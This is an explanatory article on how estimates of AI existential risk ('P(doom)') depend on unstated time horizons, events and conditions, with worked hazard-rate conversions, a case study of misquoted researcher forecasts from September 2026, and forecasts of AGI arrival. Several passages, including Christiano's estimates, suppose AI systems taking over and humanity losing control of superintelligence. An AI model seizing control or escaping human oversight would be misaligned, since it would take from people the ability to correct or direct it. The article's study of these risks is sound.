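# Putting Dates on P(doom): Horizons, Wide Intervals and Bets Between People Who Disagree

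## What a P(doom) figure leaves unsaid

P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's potential or control over its future. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(x) means the probability of x. The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the future of AI. For years it was a dark in-joke among forum members and AI researchers. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and senior scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton began to warn publicly of the dangers.

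People mostly give their P(doom) as a bare percentage. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, prints a typical list, with no column for dates: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25%; Elon Musk at 10–30%; Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, above 80%; and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%.

### The statement of September 2026

In September 2026 one such figure reached a mass audience. It did come with a date, and several reports changed it.

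On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research into making AI systems act as people intend), agreed in a reply that AI could kill all humans and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years". Neither Coxon nor Marks gave a probability. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted all three posts, but its opening sentence merged them into a single warning about "this decade".

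Some outlets reported Hubinger's figure accurately, including CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Shendruk quoted it exactly and then restated it with a different date. Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, changed it in other ways, as did the summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* and the page summary of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*.

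| Version | Probability | By when | Condition | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | more than 10% | within the next decade | none stated | his own |
| Chen, headline | 10% | 2030 | none | Coxon's |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | more than 10% | this decade | none | Anthropic researchers' |
| Shendruk, restatement | more than 10% | 2030 | none | Hubinger's |
| Maxwell, page summary | 10% | "in the future" | "without proper safeguards" | Hubinger's |

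All four altered versions occur where someone shortened the story, and the same pages also give the correct horizon in the headline, the body or a quotation.

The change of date matters most, because it credits Hubinger with a much stronger claim than the one he made. Ten years from his post is September 2036. "By 2030" allows a little over three years if the deadline is the start of 2030, and a little over four if it is the end. An event cannot be more likely to have happened by an early date than by a later one, so anyone who gives more than 10% by 2030 must also give more than 10% by 2036. But a person could agree with Hubinger's whole post and still put the chance by 2030 at 1%.

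The smaller changes matter too. "More than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, while "10%" is a single value. Chen's headline attributes a number to a man who had not given one. Maxwell's added condition changes a forecast of what will happen into a forecast of what would happen if safeguards fell short.

### One invented forecaster

Probability here means a degree of belief, unlike an airline's accident rate, which measures how often accidents have happened. If a forecaster named Ruth gives a 20% probability that AI kills all humans by the end of 2100, she considers that as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 20 red balls and 80 white ones.

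Ruth has a probability for every date, and together these make a cumulative curve, which gives the probability that the event has happened by the end of each year.

| By the end of | 2030 | 2032 | 2033 | 2035 | 2036 | 2045 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's probability | 2% | 5% | 7% | 10% | 11% | 16% | 18% | 20% |

The curve can flatten but never fall, since an event that happens by an earlier deadline has also happened by any later one. Ruth could truthfully post "more than 10% within the next decade". A reporter who turned that into "more than 10% by 2030" would overstate her belief about 2030 more than fivefold. A reader cannot work out her 2030 figure from her 2036 figure alone, because it also depends on how her hazard rate (the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet) changes over time.

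Forecasters often summarize a curve with one or two dates. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If Ruth gives extinction no chance after 2100, her curve stops at 20%, so she expects it never to happen and has no median date for it. She can still estimate when extinction would happen if it did. She divides each entry by 20% to get a conditional probability, which here is the probability that extinction happens by a given date, assuming it happens at all. Her 10% for 2035 becomes 50%, so her median date, assuming extinction happens, is 2035.

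The same division yields an interval. Her 2% by 2030 becomes 10%, and her 18% by 2060 becomes 90%, so her 80% interval runs from 2030 to 2060. If the catastrophe happens, she gives it a one-in-ten chance of coming before 2030 and a one-in-ten chance of coming after 2060. A range such as Amodei's 10–25% instead describes uncertainty about the probability and contains no dates.

The mode is the single most likely year, the one in which the curve rises most. Ruth's mode is 2033, when her curve rises by two percentage points, compared with one and a half in the years on either side. By the end of 2033 her curve has reached only 7%, out of an eventual 20%, which means she gives a 35% chance that the catastrophe comes by then if it happens at all. Her mode comes before her median because much of her probability is spread thinly over many later years. A listener who takes 2033 as her "most likely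 year" to mean even odds by 2033 has misunderstood her.

Whether anyone should believe Ruth depends on her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often such events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred separate events, about ten of them occur. Human extinction can happen only once, so her forecast of it can't be checked this way. If humanity is still here after 2036, Ruth will have given that outcome 89%, and a sceptic who put the risk at 1% will have given it 99%. The result would favour the sceptic only very weakly, by a ratio of about 1.1 to 1. Readers have to judge Ruth's calibration from her forecasts of other things, and a good record on those may not carry over to extinction.

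### The four blanks

To make sense of a P(doom) figure, a listener needs to know four things: the event, the condition, the date, and whose belief it is and what evidence supports it. If the speaker leaves one out, listeners will fill it in themselves, perhaps each differently.

The least obvious omission from a P(doom) figure is which event counts as doom. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, observes that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society. *Disambiguating Doom* distinguishes the deaths of billions, the extinction of humanity, and the loss of a large part of the future's moral value. Some forecasting panels ask about a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. These definitions overlap but are not equivalent.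 An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilization recovered. If AI systems took permanent control of the world without killing anybody, that would be an existential catastrophe but would not meet the panels' definition of a global one.

A person's P(doom) can vary widely depending on which event it refers to. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, put about 20% on an AI takeover and about 50% on humanity having in some way irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Either figure could have been listed as his P(doom). According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which doesn't specify an event. Hubinger's wording, "kill all humans", was clearer than most.

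Conditions matter just as much and are easier to leave out. Many people give their figure on the assumption that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, or superintelligence, AI that far surpasses them. Suppose Ruth gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives by 2100 and thinks AI cannot kill everyone without it. Her overall figure of 20% is then 25% on the condition that AGI arrives, because 25% of 80% is 20%. Christiano stated his condition in September 2026, when he wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence for good if people build it "without more robust alignment". He didn't say in that sentence how likely he thinks people are to do so.

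Another common assumption is that governments and companies carry on as they are. An unconditional figure includes the chance of a change of course, such as a treaty that slows development or researchers solving the problem in time, so it is usually lower than a figure conditional on no such response. Someone who says "20%" as a warning may mean either. The two call for different reactions, because the conditional figure measures the danger of doing nothing, while the unconditional one measures the danger that remains after allowing for what people will probably do.

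Some of Hinton's published P(doom) figures have no time horizon. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding 10% "in the next 20 years" a reasonable number, and also as putting the existential threat above 50%, with no horizon. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports 10–20% within three decades, while Scribner reports 10–20% from August 2026 with no horizon. The 20-year and 30-year figures could easily lie on one curve that rises over time, but nobody can place the others on it. Christiano's "within ten years of building powerful AI" has a horizon, but it starts on an unknown day, so it gives a calendar date only when combined with a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. Even "the next decade" is slightly ambiguous, since a few readers will take it to mean the 2030s.

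Quoting a P(doom) figure accurately but without its event and date can still lead to a poor comparison. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 10% figure from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers and called the two close. They are close in size, but the survey asked a different question, which covered both extinction and other outcomes as severe. Nolan gives no deadline for the survey question.

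It also matters whose belief a figure expresses. Hinton explained in 2024 that his figure above 50% was his independent impression, and that he lowered it to 10–20% after allowing for the views of colleagues who worry less. One person can therefore honestly give two figures for the same event. In Hubinger's case, the confusion was between his own view and his employer's. Financial Express, in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, noted that he had given a personal view and that Anthropic had assigned no official probability to extinction, but the Los Angeles Times summary credited the estimate to the company's researchers, in the plural.

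Hubinger gave reasons for his figure but no calculation. In his post, he pointed out that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Gaydio reported that he later added that the risk from present models is low and that he fears systems that build smarter versions of themselves. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that most non-technical people assume that 10% from a head of alignment science is an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Hinton largely agrees, and told CNN that anyone who offers these probabilities is making a wild guess.

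Critics are right that the number isn't based on a measured frequency, but a degree of belief doesn't need to be. The speaker does need to make clear what kind of number it is, because listeners can badly misunderstand it. According to Axios, people inside an AI laboratory may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would hear one-in-ten odds of disaster from an aircraft maker's head of safety.

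### When equal numbers differ and different numbers agree

Ruth's 20% is her unconditional probability that all humans will die by 2100. Karl also says "20%", but he means the probability that humanity permanently loses control of its future if someone builds superintelligence. He sees only a 10% chance that anyone will build it this century, and he thinks one such loss of control in ten would kill everybody. His probability for Ruth's event is therefore 10% × 20% × 10%, or 0.2%. Ruth thinks the event is a hundred times as likely as Karl does, but they might not notice that they disagree because both say "20%".

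Two people with the same beliefs can give different P(doom) figures. Suppose Ines says "5%" and Omar says "50%". Both believe that superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, that if it arrives there is a 50% chance that humanity immediately and permanently loses control, and that half of such losses of control would quickly kill everyone. Ines is reporting the probability of extinction by the end of 2036, which is 20% × 50% × 50%, or 5%. Omar is reporting the probability of a permanent loss of control, given superintelligence.

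Hubinger's post, short as it was, supplied an event, a deadline, a floor for the probability, an owner and a reason. It did not mention conditions, and readers have to presume that he meant none. A complete estimate takes one sentence:

> As of [today's date], [name] gives a probability of [number] that AI will cause [event] by [date], based on [evidence] and assuming [condition, or "nothing further"].

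## Converting a probability from one time span to another

Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave one for the next hundred in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk. To compare the two, a reader has to convert one figure to the other's time span, which requires assuming which years are riskiest.

### Hazard and survival

The conversion uses two quantities from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t, so it equals 1 minus the cumulative probability. For example, Ruth's 11% by the end of 2036 is a survival probability of 89%. The other quantity is the hazard rate, h(t), which can vary over time.

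To get through a run of years, humanity must get through each of them, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. Suppose the risk is 1% this year, 2% next year and 3% the year after. The chance of surviving all three is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 94.1%, which leaves a 5.9% chance of catastrophe. Calculus does the same with instants in place of years. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why things that have lasted a long time tend to last longer still, gives the general rule that survival decays exponentially with the area under the hazard curve. In symbols:

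> P(by t) = 1 − S(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The integral is the total hazard between now (time 0) and time t, and exp(−x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. A total hazard of 0.05 gives a probability of 4.9%, a total of 0.5 gives 39%, and a total of 3 gives 95%. The probability almost equals the total hazard when the total is small, but falls further below it as the total grows, because a probability cannot pass 100%. A probability P corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(1 − P), where ln is the natural logarithm.

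### If the hazard never changes

If the hazard is constant, its integral, the total hazard, is the yearly rate times the number of years. A 10% chance per decade means a total hazard of −ln(0.9), or 0.105, over the decade, which is about 1.05% a year. The end of 2050 is 24 years after the end of 2026, so the total hazard over that period is 0.253 and the probability is 22%. Over 100 years, the total is 1.05 and the probability is 65%.

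If the risk of catastrophe is 10% in each decade, humanity's chance of surviving ten decades is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, so the risk over the century is 65%. Multiplying 10% by ten would give 100%, which is wrong because a later decade can only bring the catastrophe if humanity has survived the earlier ones. The same reasoning converts a probability P from a span of A years to a span of B years without logarithms: 1 − (1 − P)^(B/A).

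The method also converts a probability over a long span to one over a shorter span. A 10% chance over 100 years is about 0.105% a year, or about 2.5% by the end of 2050.

| Stated figure | Hazard per year | Within 10 years | By the end of 2050 | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within 10 years | 1.05% | 10% | 22% | 65% |
| 10% by the end of 2050 | 0.44% | 4.3% | 10% | 36% |
| 10% within 100 years | 0.105% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 10% |

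On the same assumption, a 10% chance in the decade after Hubinger's post becomes 4.4% by the end of 2030. Someone who gives 10% for the decade but only 1% by 2030 expects the hazard to be lower before 2030 than after.

### Rising and humped hazards

A constant hazard suits dangers such as asteroids, where the risk is about the same every year, but it usually fits AI poorly. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, explains why using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as that of an asteroid strike or nuclear war, accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. A step risk comes from going through a particular event and does not accumulate afterwards. McAleese classes superintelligence as a step risk. The hazard is close to zero until someone builds a system capable of the catastrophe,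 and then it spikes. Soon afterwards, either the catastrophe has happened or humanity has a superintelligence that acts as people intend and can help prevent further disasters.

Nobody knows when the spike in hazard will come, so a forecaster who allows for many possible dates spreads the risk across them. The resulting hazard curve is a hump that starts low, climbs while dangerous systems become more likely to appear, and falls once most of the plausible dates have passed. A forecaster who expects AI to keep growing more powerful without becoming safer would draw a hazard that keeps rising.

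The hazard's shape makes a large difference even when the total for the century is fixed. Each of the three hazards below gives a 10% chance between the end of 2026 and the end of 2126. The rising one increases linearly from zero to 0.21% a year at the end of 2126. The humped one stays at zero through 2030, rises linearly to a peak of 0.70% a year at the end of 2040, then falls linearly to zero at the end of 2060.

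| Hazard | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2050 | By the end of 2060 | By the end of 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 10% |
| Rising | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 10% |
| Humped | 1.3% | 8.4% | 10% | 10% |

Three people with these curves could all truthfully say "10% within a hundred years". By the end of 2050, the cumulative probability is about fourteen times as high on the humped curve as on the rising one. On the humped curve no risk remains after 2060, while almost all of the risk on the rising curve is still to come.

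Without an assumption about how the risk is spread over time, a reader can only set limits on the converted probability. If the probability of doom this century is 10%, the probability by 2050 is between 0% and 10%. If the probability for the next decade is 10%, the probability by 2050 is at least 10% and could be as high as 100%.

### Working backwards from several dates

When a forecaster gives probabilities for several dates, a reader can roughly work out how the yearly risk changes over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by leading AI models. On September 10, 2026, the models' median probability of a global catastrophe (not necessarily extinction) with AI as its immediate cause was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

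The total hazard is −ln(0.94), or 0.0619, up to the end of 2050 and −ln(0.9953), or 0.0047, up to the end of 2030. The difference of 0.0572, spread over the twenty years of the middle span, is 0.29% a year.

| Span | Years | Cumulative probability at the end | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2026 to the end of 2030 | 4.3 | 0.47% | 0.11% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 20 | 6% | 0.29% |
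| 2051 to 2100 | 50 | 12.3% | 0.14% |

The hazard more than doubles after 2030, then halves after 2050. Extending the 2030 figure at a constant hazard would give 2.6% by 2050, less than half the forecast. The dashboard also gives 0.01% for the first twelve months. That leaves about 0.14% a year for the rest of the period to 2030, so most of the early increase comes after the first year. These are averages, so a sharp peak between 2031 and 2050 would produce the same figures as a broad one.

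The human experts on the institute's panel, who answered a similar question in May and June 2026, gave 0.3%, 2% and 5% for the same three dates. Their implied hazards are nearly constant, at about 0.07%, 0.09% and 0.06% a year. The slightly higher middle figure could be due to rounding.

Another reason for caution is that AIRO takes the median of four models separately at each date, so medians from different dates may not all lie on any one forecaster's curve. An invented panel of three forecasters shows how far the medians can be from any single curve.

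| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.5% | 1% | 20% |
| Forecaster B | 0.1% | 6% | 7% |
| Forecaster C | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Median | 0.5% | 6% | 12% |

The medians resemble AIRO's, but each comes from a different person. Between 2050 and 2100 the median rises by six percentage points, while the forecasters' own curves rise by 19, 1 and 2 points, so the median row doesn't represent any one panelist's view. AIRO's four models also disagree, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. Averaging them may therefore have produced part of the hump in the AIRO hazard. Repeating the calculation on each model's own forecasts, which the dashboard reports, would show whether it did.

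### Curves that level off

Ruth's cumulative curve levels off at 20%, which is her undated P(doom), her probability that AI will ever cause a catastrophe. A cumulative curve levels off below 100% when the total hazard over all future time is finite, and Ruth's total is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. Because an undated probability covers all future time, an undated 20% is compatible with anything from 0% to 20% by 2050.

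Under a constant hazard, the cumulative probability approaches 100% over time, however small the yearly rate. The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. Rendall (2024) points out in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that this gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but also implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000. Rendall finds the first result plausible and the other two much too pessimistic.

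Anyone with an undated P(doom) of 20% must therefore expect the hazard from AI to fall fast enough for the probability to level off, or some other disaster to strike first. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the probability levels off at about 13%. If the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, the cumulative hazard grows for ever, though very slowly, and the probability approaches 100%. Ord notes that when the cumulative hazard stays bounded, there is some chance of lasting for ever.

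### What surviving to a date changes

A year without a catastrophe rules out part of a forecaster's curve, and the rest has to be rescaled to match. The risk that remains is:

> P(catastrophe after t, given survival to t) = (plateau − P(by t)) ÷ (1 − P(by t))

If humanity reaches the end of 2036, Ruth's remaining risk is 9% divided by 89%, or about 10%. If it reaches the end of 2060, her remaining risk is 2% divided by 82%, or 2.4%. Under a constant hazard, by contrast, the chance of a catastrophe in the next century is the same after fifty safe years as it was at the start.

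Ruth's total remaining risk falls from the beginning, but her risk for the year ahead rises at first. By the end of 2032, the total has dropped from 20% to 16%, while her risk for 2033 is 2.1%, compared with an average of about 0.5% a year up to the end of 2030.

People find this combination hard to work out. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave 61 students problems of this kind. In one, there is an 80% chance that a letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. If a searcher opens seven drawers and finds them all empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 33%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 33%. No student gave a correct set of numbers, and only 12 got both directions of change right. Many left one of the two probabilities fixed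 as the drawers turned up empty.

It helps to picture ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers and two elsewhere. Once seven drawers have been found empty, three places remain, so the last drawer has a one in three chance. When Falk and colleagues included this picture in the question by describing a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, 18 of 54 new students answered correctly.

A forecaster can make the students' mistake by repeating the same undated P(doom) for a decade. The figure should fall as years pass without doom, unless the forecaster gave those years almost no probability or has seen other evidence that raises it. How quickly it should fall depends on how the probability was spread over time. A commenter on the 2011 LessWrong thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* worked this out for the arrival of AI, starting from a 90% chance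 that it would come. If that probability was spread evenly over 2000–2100 and AI had not arrived by 2090, the chance that it would still come would be 47%. If the probability followed a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, the chance would be only 17% by 2070.

Survival is also evidence about the size of the hazard. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard is constant and gives equal chances to 2% a year and 0.1% a year, for an average of 1.05%. Humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving fifty years at the higher rate and a 95% chance at the lower one. After fifty years without a catastrophe, the probability of the higher rate therefore falls from 50% to 28%, and the average hazard falls to 0.63%. Ten safe years would have lowered the average only to 0.96%. Ord uses this mechanism to show that things can seem to grow more durable with age even when nothing about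 them has changed.

In an interview for AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord argued that natural extinction risk could not be as high as 1% per century, since humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries. At 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. The argument works because asteroids and volcanoes have threatened people throughout that time. Humanity has no such record with superintelligence, a hazard that starts only when someone builds it, so we can infer almost nothing about its risk from the safe years so far.

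### The time of perils

The question of whether the hazard will fall later extends well beyond AI. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the name "time of perils" for the stage when a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Ord's version, in *The Precipice*, begins with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. He expects it to last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either learn to manage the danger or succumb to it.

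Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years at one in six from all causes and one in ten from unaligned AI. Both figures account for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risk. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, quotes Ord's caution that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", and wonders whether even that range is too precise.

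Because the book came out in 2020, its horizon is about 2120. Other writers often shorten it. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) gives the one-in-six figure as a probability by 2100, and McAleese gives the one-in-ten figure as a probability for the 21st century. If the hazard is constant, one in six over 100 years becomes 13.6% over the 80 years to 2100. If the hazard peaks early and then falls, the two figures could be almost the same. A reader can't tell which case applies from the 100-year figure alone.

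An estimate of this century's risk doesn't cover later centuries. If a one-in-six risk recurred every century, humanity would have a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years. The philosopher David Thorstad examined how persistent risk would affect the case for reducing existential risk. At a constant 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. If the peril lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, the same cut is worth 160 centuries. If the peril lasts fifty centuries before the risk drops, the cut is worth only about a tenth of a century. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend with one who faces it for a year. The first has good reason to work on surviving,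 while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do.

People who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it has enormous value can therefore be right only if the risk soon falls a long way. Thorstad doubts that it will. Those who think the risk is high blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning could suggest that the risk will grow.

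Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall. One is that humanity will become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope, but he finds that neither explains how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Greater unity, for example, might lead a country with 5% of the world's people to act on behalf of everyone. It would then serve twenty times as many people, but he thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

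Thorstad thinks the best argument that the risk will fall is probably an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can push one towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, although each country would rather let others pay for global safety.

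Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only one in 10,000 for the coming century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligence that had taken control of Earth.

Rendall replies that Thorstad treats superintelligence too much like nuclear war. If superintelligence is impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, the danger from it may not recur. A benign superintelligence might also remove other risks permanently. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested that the Stern Review's rate was at least ten times too high, and Rendall argues that even a forecaster who gives Ng's and Stern's rates equal credence should expect a much longer future. A simple calculation supports this. With equal credence in annual rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, humanity has a 31% chance of surviving 5,000 years, compared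 with 0.7% at the 0.1% rate alone.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Duration of the time of perils* summarizes a comment by Carl Shulman, who adds that aligned AI could block misaligned AI and that AI police systems could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Thorstad's paper does not answer this argument. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. His objections are therefore weakest on AI, where the main reason to expect risk to fall is that it comes from a single step. That reason holds only if humanity takes the step once. Other groups may build further superintelligences, each more capable than the last, and Rendall concedes that some risk could persist unless a benign superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors. He thinks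 it would be reasonable to put the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he called it "just my subjective judgement".

The dispute matters more for P(doom) figures with later end dates, and most for figures with no end date. Suppose two forecasters have identical curves up to 2100, when both reach 10%. One thinks the hazard from AI will be zero after that, and the other thinks it will continue at 0.1% a year. Their figures for doom by 2200 are 10% and 19%. Their undated figures are 10% and, if no other disaster comes first, nearly 100%.

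## Dating catastrophe through the arrival of advanced AI

If the danger from AI begins when somebody builds a sufficiently powerful system, the date of a catastrophe depends partly on when that system arrives. Many forecasters therefore estimate when it will arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and how long the catastrophe would then take to happen. Two people whose overall forecasts differ can compare these estimates to see where they disagree.

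### Arrival, risk and delay

The three estimates combine in a sum over all the years in which the AI might arrive, from now to the deadline T:

> P(catastrophe by the end of year T) = Σ A(y) × R(y) × D(T − y)

A(y) is the probability that the AI first arrives in year y. R(y) is the probability that AI arriving in that year ever causes the catastrophe. D(T − y) is the share of those catastrophes that happen by the deadline T, which is T − y years after arrival. The products for different years can be added because the AI can first arrive in only one year.

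Suppose advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 10% chance of arriving in 2031. In either case, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, split equally between the year of arrival and the next year. The probability of catastrophe by the end of 2030 is 10% × 20% × 50%, or 1%. By the end of 2031, an arrival in 2030 contributes its full 2% and an arrival in 2031 contributes 1%, for a total of 3%.

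R is a conditional P(doom) because it assumes the AI arrives, while the sum is unconditional. Someone can therefore raise their P(doom) for 2050 without becoming more pessimistic about what AI will do. If R is 20% and there is no delay, raising the chance of arrival by 2050 from 30% to 60% raises the chance of catastrophe by then from 6% to 12%.

### Dates from an expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts from the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's regular survey. This wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% probability of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%,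 with a slightly earlier median of 2047.

The experts' dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying each percentage by 80% accounts for that chance. The last two columns below use an invented 10% chance that AGI causes an existential catastrophe, either as soon as it arrives or exactly ten years later.

| By the end of | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | AGI, unconditional | Catastrophe, no delay | Catastrophe, ten-year delay |
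|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 4% | 2.2% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 6% | 4.7% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% | 8% | 7.4% |

The delayed figures require arrival probabilities for years between the panel's dates. This section assumes that these probabilities rise in a straight line from zero at the end of 2026. With a ten-year delay, a catastrophe by the end of 2050 requires AGI by the end of 2040. The probability of AGI by then is 21.8%, and a tenth of that gives a 2.2% probability of catastrophe.

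The reported median of 2050 is therefore conditional, although its heading in the institute's post omits the condition. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, and by the same straight-line interpolation it reaches 50% in about 2058. This estimate is approximate because it combines panel medians.

A forecaster with these beliefs could give a P(doom) of 10% given AGI, 8% by 2100, or 4% by 2050. With the ten-year delay, the 2050 figure falls to 2.2%, even though the forecaster thinks AGI is as dangerous as before.

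The 10% is only an illustration. The institute's experts gave a 5% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100. If only AGI could cause one, the risk given AGI this century would be at least about 6%. If weaker AI could also cause one, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen, the risk from AGI itself could be lower.

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post sets a different standard, which is top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

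A company might build a system that meets the performance standard but keep it for internal use, or find that it costs ten times as much as a person. That system would not count as AGI under LEAP's definition, but it could still cause a catastrophe. If the catastrophe came before LEAP's AGI date, the delay between AGI and catastrophe would be negative, and a sum that starts at that date would leave out the catastrophe.

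The question also resolves by vote, so panelists forecast whether and when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks the panel will need three years to accept it, should answer 2048. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post about an earlier wave, argues that even ideal reasoners would forecast AI progress and a panel's verdict differently. It adds that respondents probably misread the question, which was long. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question, but defended using questions it can score and maintained that the main findings stand. If a catastrophe came fast enough, there would also be no panel left to vote, and the question could not resolve.

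### Takeover, mass death and extinction

The sum also needs a single event. Takeover, mass death and extinction can come years apart, and one need not lead to the next.

Christiano's 2023 list gives separate estimates for these outcomes. It uses "powerful AI" to mean AI capable of making human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | none stated |
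| Most humans die | 20% | within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | 46% | within ten years of building powerful AI |

Christiano's 22% probability of AI takeover consists of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that AI builds later. His 20% probability that most humans die includes 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He reached 46% by adding those 9 points to the 22%, plus 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. This calculation treated the death of most humans as extinction, which he later acknowledged was imprecise. He also warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another.

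In an interview that spring, which Fortune (2023) reported, he again dated the risk from the AI's arrival. He put the chance of doom "shortly after" human-level AI at up to 50-50, and the chance of a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10–20%.

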